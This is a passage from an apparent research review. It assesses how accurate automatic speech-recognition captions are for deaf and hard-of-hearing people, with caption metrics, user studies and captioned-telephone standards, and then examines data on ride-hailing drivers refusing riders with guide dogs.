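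The United States has not settled on any of these measures for television. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024), in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, attribute this mainly to long-running disagreements among disabled viewers, captioning companies, programme makers and broadcasters. Captioners object to penalties for harmless errors and cannot keep up with some speech. Viewers can find captions with very few errors unusable because they move too quickly. Canada's experience probably also discouraged adoption. It first adopted plain WER, but captioning companies resisted, live broadcasts could not reach the targets, and Canada withdrew the rule in 2016.

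The Boston broadcaster WGBH developed a weighted error rate from surveys of caption users, but neither consumers nor the industry adopted it. A patent dispute later made the software that automated it unavailable, and the exact weights were lost. MITRE's working group wanted any replacement for WER to match users' judgements better, give the same captions the same score every time, and be affordable for hundreds of samples. Metrics that rely on human judges have trouble being consistent and affordable. Automatic metrics are cheaper, but it is often impossible to work out why they produced a particular score.

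It is also unclear how well any of these metrics reflects what viewers think. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues showed short television clips to 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and 17 hearing people, after removing as much of the caption delay as they could. They compared the viewers' ratings of the live captions with scores from four metrics. A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings fell exactly in step with rising error scores, and 0 would mean no relationship. For WER, the correlation was −0.36 when captions popped on and −0.44 when they scrolled up. The newest version of ACE had the strongest correlations, at −0.63 and −0.53. One clip with a WER of 51.9% received an average rating of 5.4 out of 7, while another with a WER of 10.8% received 3.0. On average, no more than about eight people rated each version of a clip, so these averages are noisy and the true relationship may be stronger.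 Even so, a regulator could not safely use any of the four metrics to decide which of two captioned programmes viewers would prefer.

### Lecture recordings in 2023

In June 2023, Kuhn and colleagues ran one of the broadest independent tests of speech recognition, covering ten commercial services and Whisper, an open model from OpenAI that anyone can run on their own computer. They mainly used 90 three-minute clips of university lectures and talks on YouTube, divided equally among native English speakers, people speaking English as a second language, and German speakers. They also used 30 clips from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English speech, to check whether the services did unusually well on a familiar benchmark.

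The clips were fairly easy to transcribe because each had only one speaker, and the team avoided poor recordings and, for native speakers, strong accents. For the native English lectures, the average WER was 7.0%, but the services ranged from 2.9% for Whisper to 20.1% for Google. The speakers averaged 148 words a minute, so a student would have seen about four errors a minute with Whisper and 30 with Google. Individual English transcripts ranged from no errors to 53.8%. The average WER was 10.2% for second-language English speakers and 15.3% for the German lectures.

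On the English recordings, WER was about a sixth higher for live transcription, at 10.9% when a service received the audio as a stream and 9.4% when it could process the whole file. The extra errors affect the students who most need captions while someone is speaking. Companies probably use faster, less accurate models for live speech, although the researchers could not see inside the services. Whisper, the most accurate system in the test, did not offer live transcription. The live test was slightly artificial because the team sent the audio faster than a person would speak it.

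The companies' advertising was too vague to check against these results. Microsoft promised high-quality transcription and Google "state-of-the-art accuracy", but most of the big cloud companies gave no error rate. Microsoft's average error rate of 4.4% on native English lectures may count as high quality, while Google had the worst average in the test. Scientific papers had made bolder claims, including that software had reached human accuracy. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* points out that such results can mislead when developers tune a system to one dataset, but most services in the 2023 test did about as well on real lectures as on LibriSpeech. The bigger problem was that a service with a good average could still produce a poor transcript for a particular lecturer.

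### Live text in 2026

Speech recognition has become much more accurate over two decades. In 2005, the best systems had error rates of 20% to 30% (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*). The leaders on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, now average about 4.4%. The top system gets about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5% to 12% when they speak spontaneously, which is much closer to how people talk in meetings.

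*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for live text from eleven systems. The team works at a company that makes a dictation app. In October and early November 2026, they streamed 106 recorded English messages to the systems at the speed of speech. One team member had read all the messages aloud, moving between American, South Asian, British and Irish accents. For the 73 messages recorded in a quiet room, the word error rate (WER) ranged from 3.9% to 13.6%. Counting wrong capitals and punctuation as errors raised the range to 8.8% to 22.8%.

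The 3.9% came from a Google Gemini setting that removes fillers, repeated words and false starts. The best score with default settings was 6.9%, also from Gemini. ElevenLabs' score fell from 12.8% to 5.1% with a similar setting switched on. The setting improved the score without improving recognition, because the team compared the text with the script the reader meant to say and counted accurately transcribed stumbles as errors. This scoring makes sense for someone dictating an email, but a deaf viewer may want to know that a politician hesitated before answering.

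Error rates from different studies are risky to compare. The commercial service Deepgram had an error rate of 8.3% on native English lectures in 2023 and 13.6% on English spoken in a quiet room in 2026, but it almost certainly did not get worse. The 2023 figure was for recorded files after a thorough clean-up, while the 2026 test was live and its scoring treated "seven" in place of "7" as an error. The accuracy gap between live and recorded speech has probably narrowed, since most of the systems now have live error rates below 10% even under this stricter scoring. But a message read aloud in a quiet room is easier to transcribe than a lecture, so confirming that the gap has narrowed would require testing the same speech both live and recorded.

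Systems with similar average error rates can also fail in very different ways. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe and Zoom's Scribe service had error rates of 7.3% and 7.4% on quiet speech. On whispered speech, OpenAI's rate rose only to 8.8%, while Zoom's rose to 34.7%, mostly because it left words out. The whispered set had only 16 messages from one person, but a similar split appeared among 107 other speakers, with four systems omitting between 7% and 31% of whispered words and six omitting under 2%. Few people whisper throughout a meeting, and Scribe may not behave like the captions in Zoom's meeting app. Still, missing words are a serious problem for deaf readers because an empty caption line looks the same whether the system missed speech or nobody spoke.

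The software around the recogniser can affect caption accuracy as much as the recogniser itself. Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind a voice activity detector, which detects whether anybody is speaking. When the detector removed audio it classified as silence, Whisper's word error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The team also built 400 recordings that switch from one language to another. With only English selected, three systems lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of the recordings. A benchmark score for the underlying model would not reveal either problem, so a university choosing captions for a bilingual seminar should test the finished product with the settings it plans to use.

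### Accents and plausible mistakes

Harrington and colleagues examined the errors that make up an error rate of about 10%. They tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on conversation from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester in England. Each spoke for about five minutes in a quiet room, wearing his own microphone. All had regional accents, and some had a Punjabi family background.

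Error rates varied widely around the average. A companion study, *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026), reports that nine of the thirteen men had error rates between 6% and 8.5%. The lowest rate was 3.06% and the highest was 32.39%. The three men with the worst transcripts were all from the group without a Punjabi background, so a broad accent label would have been a poor guide to who needed help.

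This makes it hard to say how far the gap in accuracy between accents has closed. Earlier research, which Kuhn and colleagues summarise, found error rates almost twice as high for Black American speakers as for white ones across every company tested. The British recordings include no speakers with a standard accent for comparison, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of accent from that of casual speech. They do show that a modern system can transcribe most people in a room tolerably well but one very badly.

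Of the 1,341 errors, 59% were substitutions, 37% were deletions and 4% were insertions. The researchers judged that 88.5% of the substitutions did not keep the original meaning, but this includes small changes such as "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that". A more useful figure is the 26.5% of substitutions that changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding much like the real words. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and "When's he coming?" became "When did you come in?" That is roughly three such errors per minute of speech, although one man accounted for almost 400 of the 1,341 errors.

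Even experts who can hear the audio can miss the software's errors. The researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's output, and trained linguists missed several errors in the first rounds of checking. Kuhn and colleagues also started from an automatic transcript, made by Whisper, and had two people correct it. If they missed a few of Whisper's errors, its lead over the commercial services would look slightly bigger than it was.

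The software wrote "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, and at other times wrote "Baffin", "Brazil" or "profile". If it is as inconsistent with drug names, a clinic cannot assume that a name captioned correctly at the start of an appointment will be correct ten minutes later. Deletions can be just as serious. In one recording, the software left out eleven seconds of speech, or about 50 words.

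Meetings are probably harder to caption than the recordings used in these tests. Harrington and colleagues used extracts with one speaker at a time, and most of the English results in the 2026 dictation test came from a single reader. Neither study tested a group of people around a table sharing one laptop microphone, so their error rates are best read as what captions might achieve in a meeting under good conditions.

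### Deaf speakers' voices

Error rates can be far higher when the speaker is deaf. In the test of *EvolveCaptions*, the system that adapts to one person's voice, twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people read scripts of about 600 words aloud. The median WER was 49.5% in the first round. Between rounds, hearing partners marked errors in the captions, and the participants recorded short sentences containing the words the software had missed. The system then retrained itself on those recordings. By the fifth round, the median had fallen to 34.5%. All twelve participants had lower error rates than in the first round, after recording a median of about four and a half minutes of extra speech.

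A WER of 34.5% still means about one error for every three words, which is far too many for a job interview. But the study used Whisper-base, a small model that the researchers could retrain in under a minute. The best current products use much larger models and may start from a far lower error rate. The study is good evidence that a few minutes of personalized training helps, but it does not show how accurately today's leading systems transcribe deaf people's speech.

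*Automated Speech Intelligibility Assessment Using AI-Based Transcription in Children with Cochlear Implants* (2025) compares an AI model with three untrained listeners on the same recordings. For children with normal hearing, the model had an average WER of 20.5%, while the listeners averaged 15.2%, 15.9% and 19.2%. The model's error rate was far higher than a benchmark score of 4.4%, but only slightly higher than the listeners'. The same test with deaf adults and current products would show how much of the error comes from the software and how much a stranger would also mishear.

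### Standards for captioned telephones

A captioned telephone displays the other caller's words as text. Americans have used captioned telephones since 2004, with captions produced by human captioners, automatic speech recognition (ASR) or both. The industry still had no standard way to measure the captions in February 2023, when MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, brought together deaf and hard-of-hearing advocates, captioning companies and researchers to advise the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The group published its final report in June 2024.

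The group proposed measuring word error rate (WER) and delay, and surveying which services include punctuation and non-speech information such as a baby crying. Delay runs from when the user hears the end of a word to when the whole word appears on the screen. Testers would time at least 20 words per call to the nearest tenth of a second, spread across the beginning, middle and end of people's turns. If the caller says "apples" and the caption first reads "oranges", the delay is measured to when "oranges" appears. A service could therefore score well on delay by guessing quickly and correcting mistakes later, so the group wanted testers to track corrections separately.

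The testing plan is more demanding than the usual benchmark. The calls would be unscripted and new to the companies, and would roughly match the mix of real calls, with extra emergency calls because of their importance. The speakers would include elderly people, children under eight and people with deaf accents. An independent organisation would run the tests and publish general results with their margins of error. The recordings would stay secret until the testers stopped using them, so that companies couldn't tune their software to them.

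Support for the group's six recommendations varied. Members unanimously agreed that the FCC should start work on a formal standard, keep refining the metrics, adopt the testing plan, and fund or do more research before setting thresholds, which should be the same for human captioners and software. They also agreed that captions good enough to give deaf callers equivalent phone service might not yet be possible by any measure. Ten members supported the proposed set of measurements. Everyone wanted more openness about research, but members disagreed about how much should become public and when.

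Word error rate (WER) was the most contested choice. The group knew the measure's weaknesses and gave its own example of a missing "not", in a sentence about a penicillin allergy. It still recommended WER until a better measure was available, because WER is cheap, easy to explain and consistent. The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning, which represents captioners, objected to using WER alone and warned against setting the minimum at the lowest accuracy that services can currently achieve. Captioners have a commercial interest in a measure that shows what humans do well, but advocates for deaf people also signed the statement. The group set no pass mark and admitted that its failure to survey a large number of users was "a significant weakness".

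### What accuracy scores cannot show

An accuracy score measures the caption text and does not directly measure whether viewers understood it. In a pilot study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched clips without sound and rated how much they had understood. The correlation between their ratings and word error rate (WER) was only −0.16. This does not prove that errors are harmless, because people are not always good judges of their own understanding. A viewer who reads a plausible but false sentence may feel that they followed it perfectly. Testing whether errors reduce understanding would require asking viewers questions about what was said.

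Accuracy scores also don't measure fatigue. Someone might be able to decode strange phrases throughout a three-minute test clip but not a two-hour lecture at the same WER, so tests with short clips cannot detect when a student gives up.

A good transcript also does not prove that a deaf person could take part, because perfect captions can still arrive too late for a reply. WER does not measure the work that deaf speakers do to make the software recognise their speech. Participants in the *EvolveCaptions* study described slowing down, exaggerating their pronunciation, rehearsing what they would say and moving to quieter places. Some gave up speaking and typed instead. If a deaf employee says only three rehearsed sentences in a meeting, the captions could have an excellent WER even though the employee would have said much more to colleagues who could understand their speech.

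## Studies with deaf and hard-of-hearing participants

Several teams have given deaf and hard-of-hearing people captions to use and asked for their opinions, but far fewer have tested what the participants understood.

### A mock visit to the doctor

Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*, tested captions in a patient room at a University of Michigan family clinic. Ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults attended mock appointments about back pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Medical students playing the doctor followed scripts and wore surgical masks, which muffled their speech and hid their lips. Two iPads on the table showed the patient and the doctor the same captions, produced by Google's speech-to-text service.

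The participants rated 29 appointments. They found the captions easy to watch in 26 (90%), trusted them at least somewhat in 26, found them not at all distracting in 25 (86%) and were satisfied in 22 (76%). In interviews at the end, all ten said they were satisfied. A member of the research team read the interview questions aloud, which may have encouraged polite answers.

The researchers compared the doctors' captioned words with transcripts by professional CART captioners. The word error rate (WER) ranged from 12.2% to 22.8% for a single appointment, and from 12.7% to 16.7% for each participant's appointments combined. The lowest rate is about one error in eight words. Many errors were probably harmless, and a few may have been the captioners' own. But the software tended to get medical terms wrong, and the researchers did not count how many errors changed a drug, a diagnosis or an instruction.

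The woman whose captions had the highest overall error rate, 16.7%, was one of the most enthusiastic participants. She said she stopped thinking about the captions after a few lines because "it just worked", and that they were more accurate than the phone captions she normally used. Another woman, whose captions had an error rate of 13.1%, "felt confident nothing important was missed". She may have been right, since people can fill gaps from context and what they hear. But she had no transcript to check the captions against, and nobody asked her afterwards what the doctor had told her to do.

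Eight of the ten participants read lips at least some of the time, which the masks prevented. One said the captions made the masked doctor "leaps better" to follow, while another said captions would not replace lip reading. Others wondered how well the software would transcribe harder medical vocabulary and who would have access to the transcript.

The study had no appointments without captions and none with live human captioning (CART), so it cannot show how much the captions helped or how they compare with CART. Every participant preferred spoken English and wore hearing aids or cochlear implants, and most had used captions before. The results reasonably support offering captions at a routine visit to a patient who would otherwise face a masked doctor with no help, but they only weakly support refusing CART to someone choosing between two cancer treatments.

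### Hearing people who correct the captions

Having ordinary people correct automatic captions as they appear is cheaper than using a trained captioner. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann tested this approach in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*. Sixty hearing people, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three. They listened to a ten-minute German science video and corrected the automatic transcript as it appeared word by word in a shared document. The researchers tried four ways of dividing the work, such as having editors take turns with chunks of text or delaying the audio for some of them.

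On average, the groups cut the WER from 9.3% to 6.2%, and no way of dividing the work was significantly better than another. In a script of 1,381 words, errors fell from about 128 to about 86, or roughly 14 fewer per editor. The editors also fixed some punctuation and capital letters, although the researchers had told them to ignore both, so the captions may have become easier to read than the WER indicates.

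The editors missed much of the video while correcting the captions. In a quiz afterwards, they answered an average of 4 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for 15 people who had only watched, and 33 of the 60 editors said they could not follow the content at all. They also rated their mental workload at 44 on a 100-point scale, compared with 13 for those who only watched. A university therefore shouldn't ask a hearing student to correct captions during a lecture that the student needs to learn from. The researchers recommend dedicated editors, but paying three people to edit during a lecture brings back some of the cost that automatic captions were supposed to remove.

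A conversation partner might do the job alone, as in the test of *EvolveCaptions*. But that study included only six hearing partners and could not separate the effect of a partner's skill from that of the system.

The German team also held three focus groups with 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, including a group of signers. They watched the same video in four parts, with caption error rates of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%, and rated how understandable each part was. They rated the two more accurate parts significantly higher than the other two, with no significant difference within either pair. So captions may become noticeably harder to follow as the error rate rises from 5% to 10%. However, each error rate was used for a different part of the video, so a difficult passage could have affected the ratings.

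The focus groups did not see the captions that the editors had corrected, because the researchers wanted to avoid results that depended on one particular group of editors. The researchers compared error rates instead and concluded that 6.2% was close to the range that readers had rated well. But readers had not rated any captions with error rates between 5% and 10%. The study is good evidence that untrained people can remove about a third of the caption errors when a professional speaker talks clearly, but it does not show whether deaf readers would notice the improvement.

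The focus groups rated the importance of accuracy at 6.2 on a seven-point scale, capital letters at 5.9 and punctuation at 5.5. German capitalises every noun, so English readers might care less about capitals. Most participants described bad experiences with automatic captions and found human mistakes easier to forgive. "A human being should still stand between AI and us," one said. These views may partly reflect older and worse software, since participants were recalling past events and did not compare human and automatic captions of the same speech.

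### Delay can matter more than who wrote the captions

Thompson and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in their study of live television. They recruited 216 regular caption users across the United States, of whom 72% used American Sign Language and 13% were hearing. The participants watched short clips of news, sport, talk shows and other programmes, and gave 4,832 sets of ratings. Some clips had the original broadcast captions, probably written mostly by humans, and others had ASR captions from a company that supplies broadcasters. The researchers showed each kind both in sync with the sound and late. The late broadcast captions kept their original delay, averaging about 8.5 seconds, and the late ASR captions ran two seconds behind.

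| Captions | Quality, out of 7 | Self-rated understanding, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, in sync | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Broadcast, in sync | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| ASR, two seconds late | 4.81 | 5.49 |
| Broadcast, original delay | 3.66 | 4.74 |

When both were in sync, viewers rated broadcast captions and automatic speech recognition (ASR) captions about equally, although the broadcast captions had a word error rate (WER) of 33.8% and the ASR captions 17.2%. WER counts a captioner's harmless paraphrase as several errors, which may explain part of the mismatch. WER also predicted ratings much less well for ASR captions than for broadcast captions. A regulator that relied on WER would therefore overestimate how much better viewers find ASR captions.

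Only 11 of the 70 broadcast transcripts and 4 of the 70 ASR transcripts scored at least 98 on the NER scale, the usual threshold for good captions. Matching typical American broadcast captions is an achievement for software, but it doesn't show that ASR is as good as a CART captioner who has prepared for a particular meeting.

With realistic delays, participants rated ASR captions more than a point higher than broadcast captions. Hard-of-hearing viewers rated late broadcast captions especially low, about two points below the same captions in sync. They were more likely than deaf viewers to listen while reading, so they could hear the mismatch. One participant preferred "incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words" to better ones that lagged. Another described giving up on late captions and relying on unreliable hearing instead. Some of the delay may come from broadcasters' equipment,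 so a human captioner in a meeting room could be considerably faster.

The ratings have some limits as evidence about live viewing. Participants could replay a clip as often as they liked, unlike in a conversation, and they judged their own understanding. About 77% had a university degree. When the researchers asked separately about live captions in general, 52% of participants were somewhat or very frustrated with them and 23% were satisfied.

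### Who is speaking?

Television clips and two-person appointments leave out group conversations, which are harder to caption. Dementyev, Parvaix and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 Americans for *SpeechCompass*, a Google project. All used captions to understand people at least several times a week, for two hours or more on those days. From a list of possible problems, 60% chose background noise and 46% chose captions running different speakers' words together. More than two thirds were in group conversations or other situations that such captions handle badly several times a week.

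Those figures describe heavy users of captions, who may not be deaf. Google's rules stopped the team from asking about hearing levels or sign language. Only 7% of the respondents were 65 or over, the age group in which hearing loss is most common, while 60% were under 35. Some may have used captions to follow speech in a second language or on a bad phone line.

The team then built a phone case with four microphones that detects the direction of a voice from tiny differences in when the sound reaches each one. The phone can colour each speaker's words differently or put an arrow beside them. Eight deaf or hard-of-hearing people from Google turned off any hearing aids and sat between two researchers who chatted across a small table. They tried plain captions and six other displays for five minutes each.

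All eight participants said that showing the direction of speech was valuable. They liked coloured text best, rating it 2.6 on average on a scale from −3 to +3, and were evenly split on a dot that moved around the edge of the screen. One worried that bright moving shapes would attract unwanted attention. But the speakers were the researchers who had designed the system, talking in a quiet room, and they did not test whether participants followed the conversation any better. Participants also only had to follow other people's conversation, which is easier than finding the right moment to join in.

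*VocalEyes* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people could tell who was speaking. The system shows augmented-reality captions over the wearer's view of the room, learns each person's voice from their introduction, and marks the face of whoever is talking. In scripted small-group meetings, 20 participants with typical hearing identified the speaker correctly 47.2% of the time with plain captions and 87.3% with the full system. This makes it likely that deaf readers also have trouble telling who is speaking from plain captions, but experienced caption users may have learned to work it out from faces and context, so the system could help them less.

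### Tests of understanding

In *Preferences and Listening Efficiency of Adults With Cochlear Implants During Online Communication*, Perea Pérez, Hartley and colleagues (2025) compared 50 British adults with cochlear implants and 50 people of similar age who used no hearing device. Participants first watched recorded video calls and could switch between sound alone, sound with video, and video with captions. Most people with implants preferred the captions, which were only moderately accurate in this part of the study. They said captions made the conversation easier to follow, though some disliked having one more thing to watch.

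Participants then took a speech-recognition test with 60 clips, each about two and a half seconds long. After each clip, they picked three words they had heard, choosing each from four options. For "twelve", the other options included "delve" and "thirty". The researchers combined accuracy and speed into one measure, since someone who understands a sentence only after a long pause will struggle in a real conversation. People with implants did better when they could see the speaker's face, and even better with captions, but they still scored below the hearing group.

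The captions in this test contained no errors, so recognition mistakes can't explain the remaining gap. Reading captions while watching and listening may take more effort than hearing well. An organisation therefore can't assume that accurate captions let a deaf employee follow a video meeting as well as hearing colleagues do. However, the test used only single sentences, so its results may not apply to following an argument for an hour.

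Providers often have to decide whether to offer deaf signers captions, an interpreter or both. Pavani and Leonetti (2026), in *On the Coexistence of Captions and Sign Language as Accessibility Solutions*, searched three research databases for experiments on how much deaf students learned from each. Out of 512 records, they found only four suitable papers, published between 2004 and 2022, and their results conflict.

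In a lecture experiment by Marschark and colleagues with 95 deaf university students, those who read a condensed text version of the speech scored better on a quiz than those who had an interpreter or both. In their next experiment, with 60 students, none of the three options tested (condensed text, CART and interpreting) was clearly better than the others. Yoon and Kim tested 62 deaf signers in Korea and found that those who had captions and an interpreter understood an educational video better than those who had only the interpreter. By contrast, the 54 university students in Almalhy's study did worst when they had both captions and signing. Captions alone worked best for videos that taught facts when students were tested soon afterward, while signing alone worked best for videos that taught a procedure.

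The layout may explain some of the disagreement. A student who has to look between the interpreter, the slides and the captions in a lecture hall will miss things, whereas a single screen can show them side by side. All four studies also included only participants who could read well enough to follow the captions, which excluded the signers whom captions serve worst. The research therefore doesn't support replacing an interpreter with captions for a student who finds written English difficult.

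None of these studies quizzed deaf people on what they had learned from automatic captions with real recognition errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann gave a quiz, but to the hearing editors. Giving deaf viewers the same quiz, some after reading automatic captions and others after reading CART, would be a fairly cheap way to fill the gap.

### Are imperfect captions better than none?

The argument for imperfect captions is strongest where there would otherwise be none. *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia* (Shiver and Wolfe, 2015) examined online video for deaf people when the high cost of captioning was a major obstacle. According to A11y Paradise's summary of the paper, 89% of participants preferred automatic captions to none. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so the preference is probably at least as strong now.

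Some people have no realistic chance of getting a human captioner. In *Toward Language Justice*, a 2025 diary and interview study of caption users, some deaf and hard-of-hearing participants could request CART (live captioning by a person) at school or work. Participants with other disabilities could not, because, as one put it, "they want you to have a [specific] diagnosis". Switching off automatic captions because of errors would leave people without access to CART with no captions at all.

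People may prefer bad captions to none without understanding more with them. Captions with enough errors could reduce understanding if they draw a reader's eyes away from the speaker's lips and then supply the wrong words. The participants in Michigan clearly felt that the captions helped, but their doctors wore masks, so the participants could not lip-read. Perea Pérez and colleagues measured a benefit over video alone, but their captions had no errors. Fairly accurate captions probably help most people who read well, but nobody has established the error rate at which they stop helping.

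None of this answers the objection that organisations can use automatic captions as a reason to refuse CART. The 89% figure is irrelevant to a deaf student whose university does so, because the student's alternative to automatic captions is a human captioner. A11y Paradise limits its conclusion to organisations that cannot afford professional captions for everything. A university that can afford CART for a seminar needs evidence that automatic captions work for the student in that seminar.

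Automatic and professional captioning can coexist. UC Davis, a public university in California, automatically captions every video that staff upload to its video platform. It also offers professional captioning for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, and its disability centre arranges CART (live captioning by a person) in classrooms. It seems right to provide automatic captions to everyone without treating them as a reason to refuse a student who asks for more. However, a published policy does not guarantee that every student who asks for a captioner gets one.

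None of these studies measures how often automatic captions replace human captioning. Legal disputes can show that a particular organisation refused to provide a captioner, but not how common such refusals are or whether they have increased. To find out, researchers could collect accommodation records from universities that turned on automatic captions at different times. They could then compare, before and after the change, how many students asked for CART, how many received it, and what reasons the universities gave for refusing.

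Even a fall in requests would be hard to interpret. Some students may stop asking because automatic captions are good enough for their classes, and others because they expect the university to refuse. The researchers would have to interview students who never made a request, since the records would not include them.

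## Test rides, complaint records and surveys of guide-dog users

Counts of refused rides are similarly incomplete, because they usually include a refusal only if the rider reports it. The main American figures also look hard to reconcile. In the National Federation of the Blind's *Lyft Testing—Year Three* (2020), volunteers with service animals reported that drivers had refused 25% of their rides. Uber's records for 2017 and 2018 work out to about five complaints of service-animal refusals per million trips. In two surveys from 2023, roughly four in five guide-dog users said that a driver had refused them at least once.

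All of these figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. The 25% is a share of the rides that volunteers chose to report. Uber's rate covers everyone's trips, nearly all of them without a service dog, and the surveys count people who may have used the apps for years. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how likely a driver is to refuse a guide dog on a given ride, which is what a blind person ordering a car would rather know.

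### Volunteers' test rides

The National Federation of the Blind (2017) launched its testing programme for Uber and Lyft in May 2017, after both companies had settled discrimination claims. Uber's settlement included $225,000 for this work, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Volunteers took their ordinary trips, not rides scheduled by the organisation, and could then fill in an online questionnaire. They gave the date and place, and said whether they had told the driver about the dog, been refused the ride or complained. Those who got a ride could also report disrespectful treatment or a cleaning fee. The organisation gave grants to state branches that produced a meaningful number of reports.

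Between March 2019 and February 2020, volunteers filed 476 reports about Lyft, and 119 of them described a refusal. In 59 of those cases, the rider had told the driver by text, by phone or in person that the dog was a service animal. Many of the other 60 drivers may also have known, since a guide dog's harness is usually easy to see. Problems were less common on the 357 rides that went ahead, where volunteers reported disrespectful treatment 13 times and cleaning fees twice.

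Drivers refused 7 of the 50 rides reported in Nashville (14%) and 7 of the 13 reported in Washington (54%). Washington's drivers were not necessarily four times as likely to refuse a guide dog, because volunteers decided which rides to report. Even if the 13 Washington reports had been a random sample, the true refusal rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from 25% to 81%.

Volunteers' choice of which rides to report seems to have affected the results. In the five cities with the most reports, drivers refused 34 of 208 rides, or 16%. In the other nine, they refused 37 of 93, or 40%. The National Federation of the Blind's *Lyft Testing—Year One* (2018) shows a similar split, with 17% in the five cities with the most reports and 31% in the other eight. The more likely explanation is that volunteers in the cities with the most reports also logged uneventful rides, while people elsewhere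 mostly remembered the questionnaire after a refusal. In that case, the national figure of 25% is too high. It is also possible that drivers in the cities with few reports really did refuse more often.

But the questionnaire could also miss refusals. One volunteer told three drivers in turn about a service dog, and two cancelled before the third accepted. The volunteer waited an extra 15 minutes but wrote that the ride "was not ultimately denied". That is a success if we count trips, but probably two refusals out of three if we count drivers. Jeff Clark's four cancellations in 17 minutes in Philadelphia would similarly be one bad trip or four refusals. The organisation says it can't tell whether refusals are over- or underrepresented, and it warns against using the reports to work out trends.

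The results for individual cities show why that warning is sensible:

| Area | Rides refused, May 2017 to February 2018 | Rides refused, March 2019 to February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville | 1 of 34 (3%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Sacramento | 5 of 7 (71%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| Seattle | 9 of 49 (18%) | 5 of 42 (12%) |
| Washington | 3 of 19 (16%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All 13 areas in both reports | 40 of 189 (21%) | 70 of 297 (24%) |

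Sacramento seems to have improved a lot, but volunteers there filed almost six times as many reports in the later period. Across the 13 areas, the rise from 21% to 24% is small enough to be due to chance. Monthly refusal rates in the first year ranged from 4% in May 2017, when drivers refused one of 25 rides, to 41% in September, when they refused seven of 17. There seems to be no public report for the year in between.

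The volunteers' comments may be more useful than the percentages. The National Federation of the Blind's *Rideshare Testing*, an article published after the first year, describes a driver who locked his doors, told Maura Gay that he didn't take dogs, and waited until he could report her as a no-show. Another driver refused Terry Lopez and three friends because he counted the guide dog as a fifth passenger. In the later report, a driver who had just been shown Lyft's policy said the company would only give him a warning, which he preferred to taking the dog. Better training might have helped with Lopez's driver, but probably not with the driver who expected a warning, since he already knew the rule.

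Measuring the refusal rate would take a different kind of test. Researchers could send pairs of people to the same places at the same times, one with a guide dog and one without, and record every request from start to finish. Drivers sometimes cancel on passengers without dogs too, so the difference between the two groups' cancellation rates would estimate the dog's effect. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 10% cancellation rate from a 5% one, the researchers would need about 430 requests in each group. That is more than the volunteers reported in a year, but a regulator or university could reasonably collect that many.

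The questionnaire on the National Federation of the Blind's *Rideshare Discrimination* page now invites people to report only discrimination. That makes sense for an organisation gathering material for legal advocacy, but without data on successful rides, nobody can use the responses to calculate what share of rides drivers refuse.

### Uber's complaint records

Uber had to share its complaint figures with the lawyers for blind riders who had sued it. In spring 2020, the lawyers sent riders a letter, reproduced on LexBlog, with the U.S. totals. Between February 16, 2017, and the end of 2018, Uber received 11,295 complaints that drivers had refused rides because of service animals, or about 500 a month. It also received 3,268 reports of other service-animal discrimination.

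These records cover the whole country and don't depend on who joined a testing programme. But they count complaints rather than confirmed refusals. Some riders may have been wrong about why a driver cancelled, and many who were refused probably never complained.

It is also hard to say whether things improved. The lawyers wrote that the number of refusals, which varied from month to month, did not appear to have fallen materially by December 2018. In June 2020 they told the court that Uber had received more than 21,000 service-animal complaints since 2017, according to RBGG, one of the law firms involved. The earlier total, which included reports of other discrimination, was 14,563, or roughly 650 a month. The monthly average after 2018 was about 370 if the new total ran up to June 2020, or about 540 if it stopped at the end of 2019. The pandemic sharply reduced travel in spring 2020, so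 even a large fall in complaints wouldn't prove that drivers were behaving better.

In *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Extend the Court's Jurisdiction and Modify Settlement* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded from the riders' data that Uber had reduced discrimination, "albeit only slightly". He also agreed to keep some of the precise complaint figures secret, after Uber argued that the public could draw unfair comparisons with its competitors, none of which published such figures.

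Uber had a point, since a company with an easy complaint form could look worse than one whose form is hard to find. But keeping complaint figures secret prevents riders and researchers from checking whether a company is improving. Regulators could make the comparison fairer by requiring every large ride-hailing company to publish the same figures and explain how riders can complain.

More recent figures are vaguer. According to ABC News, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Uber and Lyft each receive thousands of disability discrimination complaints a year. Those totals include complaints about wheelchairs and other matters, so they aren't comparable to Uber's service-animal complaints from 2017 and 2018.

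Minnesota's settlement with Lyft may produce better data, although the state and the company describe the reporting differently. The state's human rights commissioner, Rebecca Lucero, said Lyft would have to report on each cancelled ride during three years of monitoring, according to MPR News' *Minnesota settlement with Lyft guarantees rideshares for people with a service animal* (2026). Lyft told KROC News that it would provide "aggregate reporting" on potential violations of its service-animal policy in Minnesota.

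A list of individual cancellations could help officials find refusals that nobody had complained about, while totals of potential violations would include only the cases that Lyft had already identified.

### The dispute over the denominator

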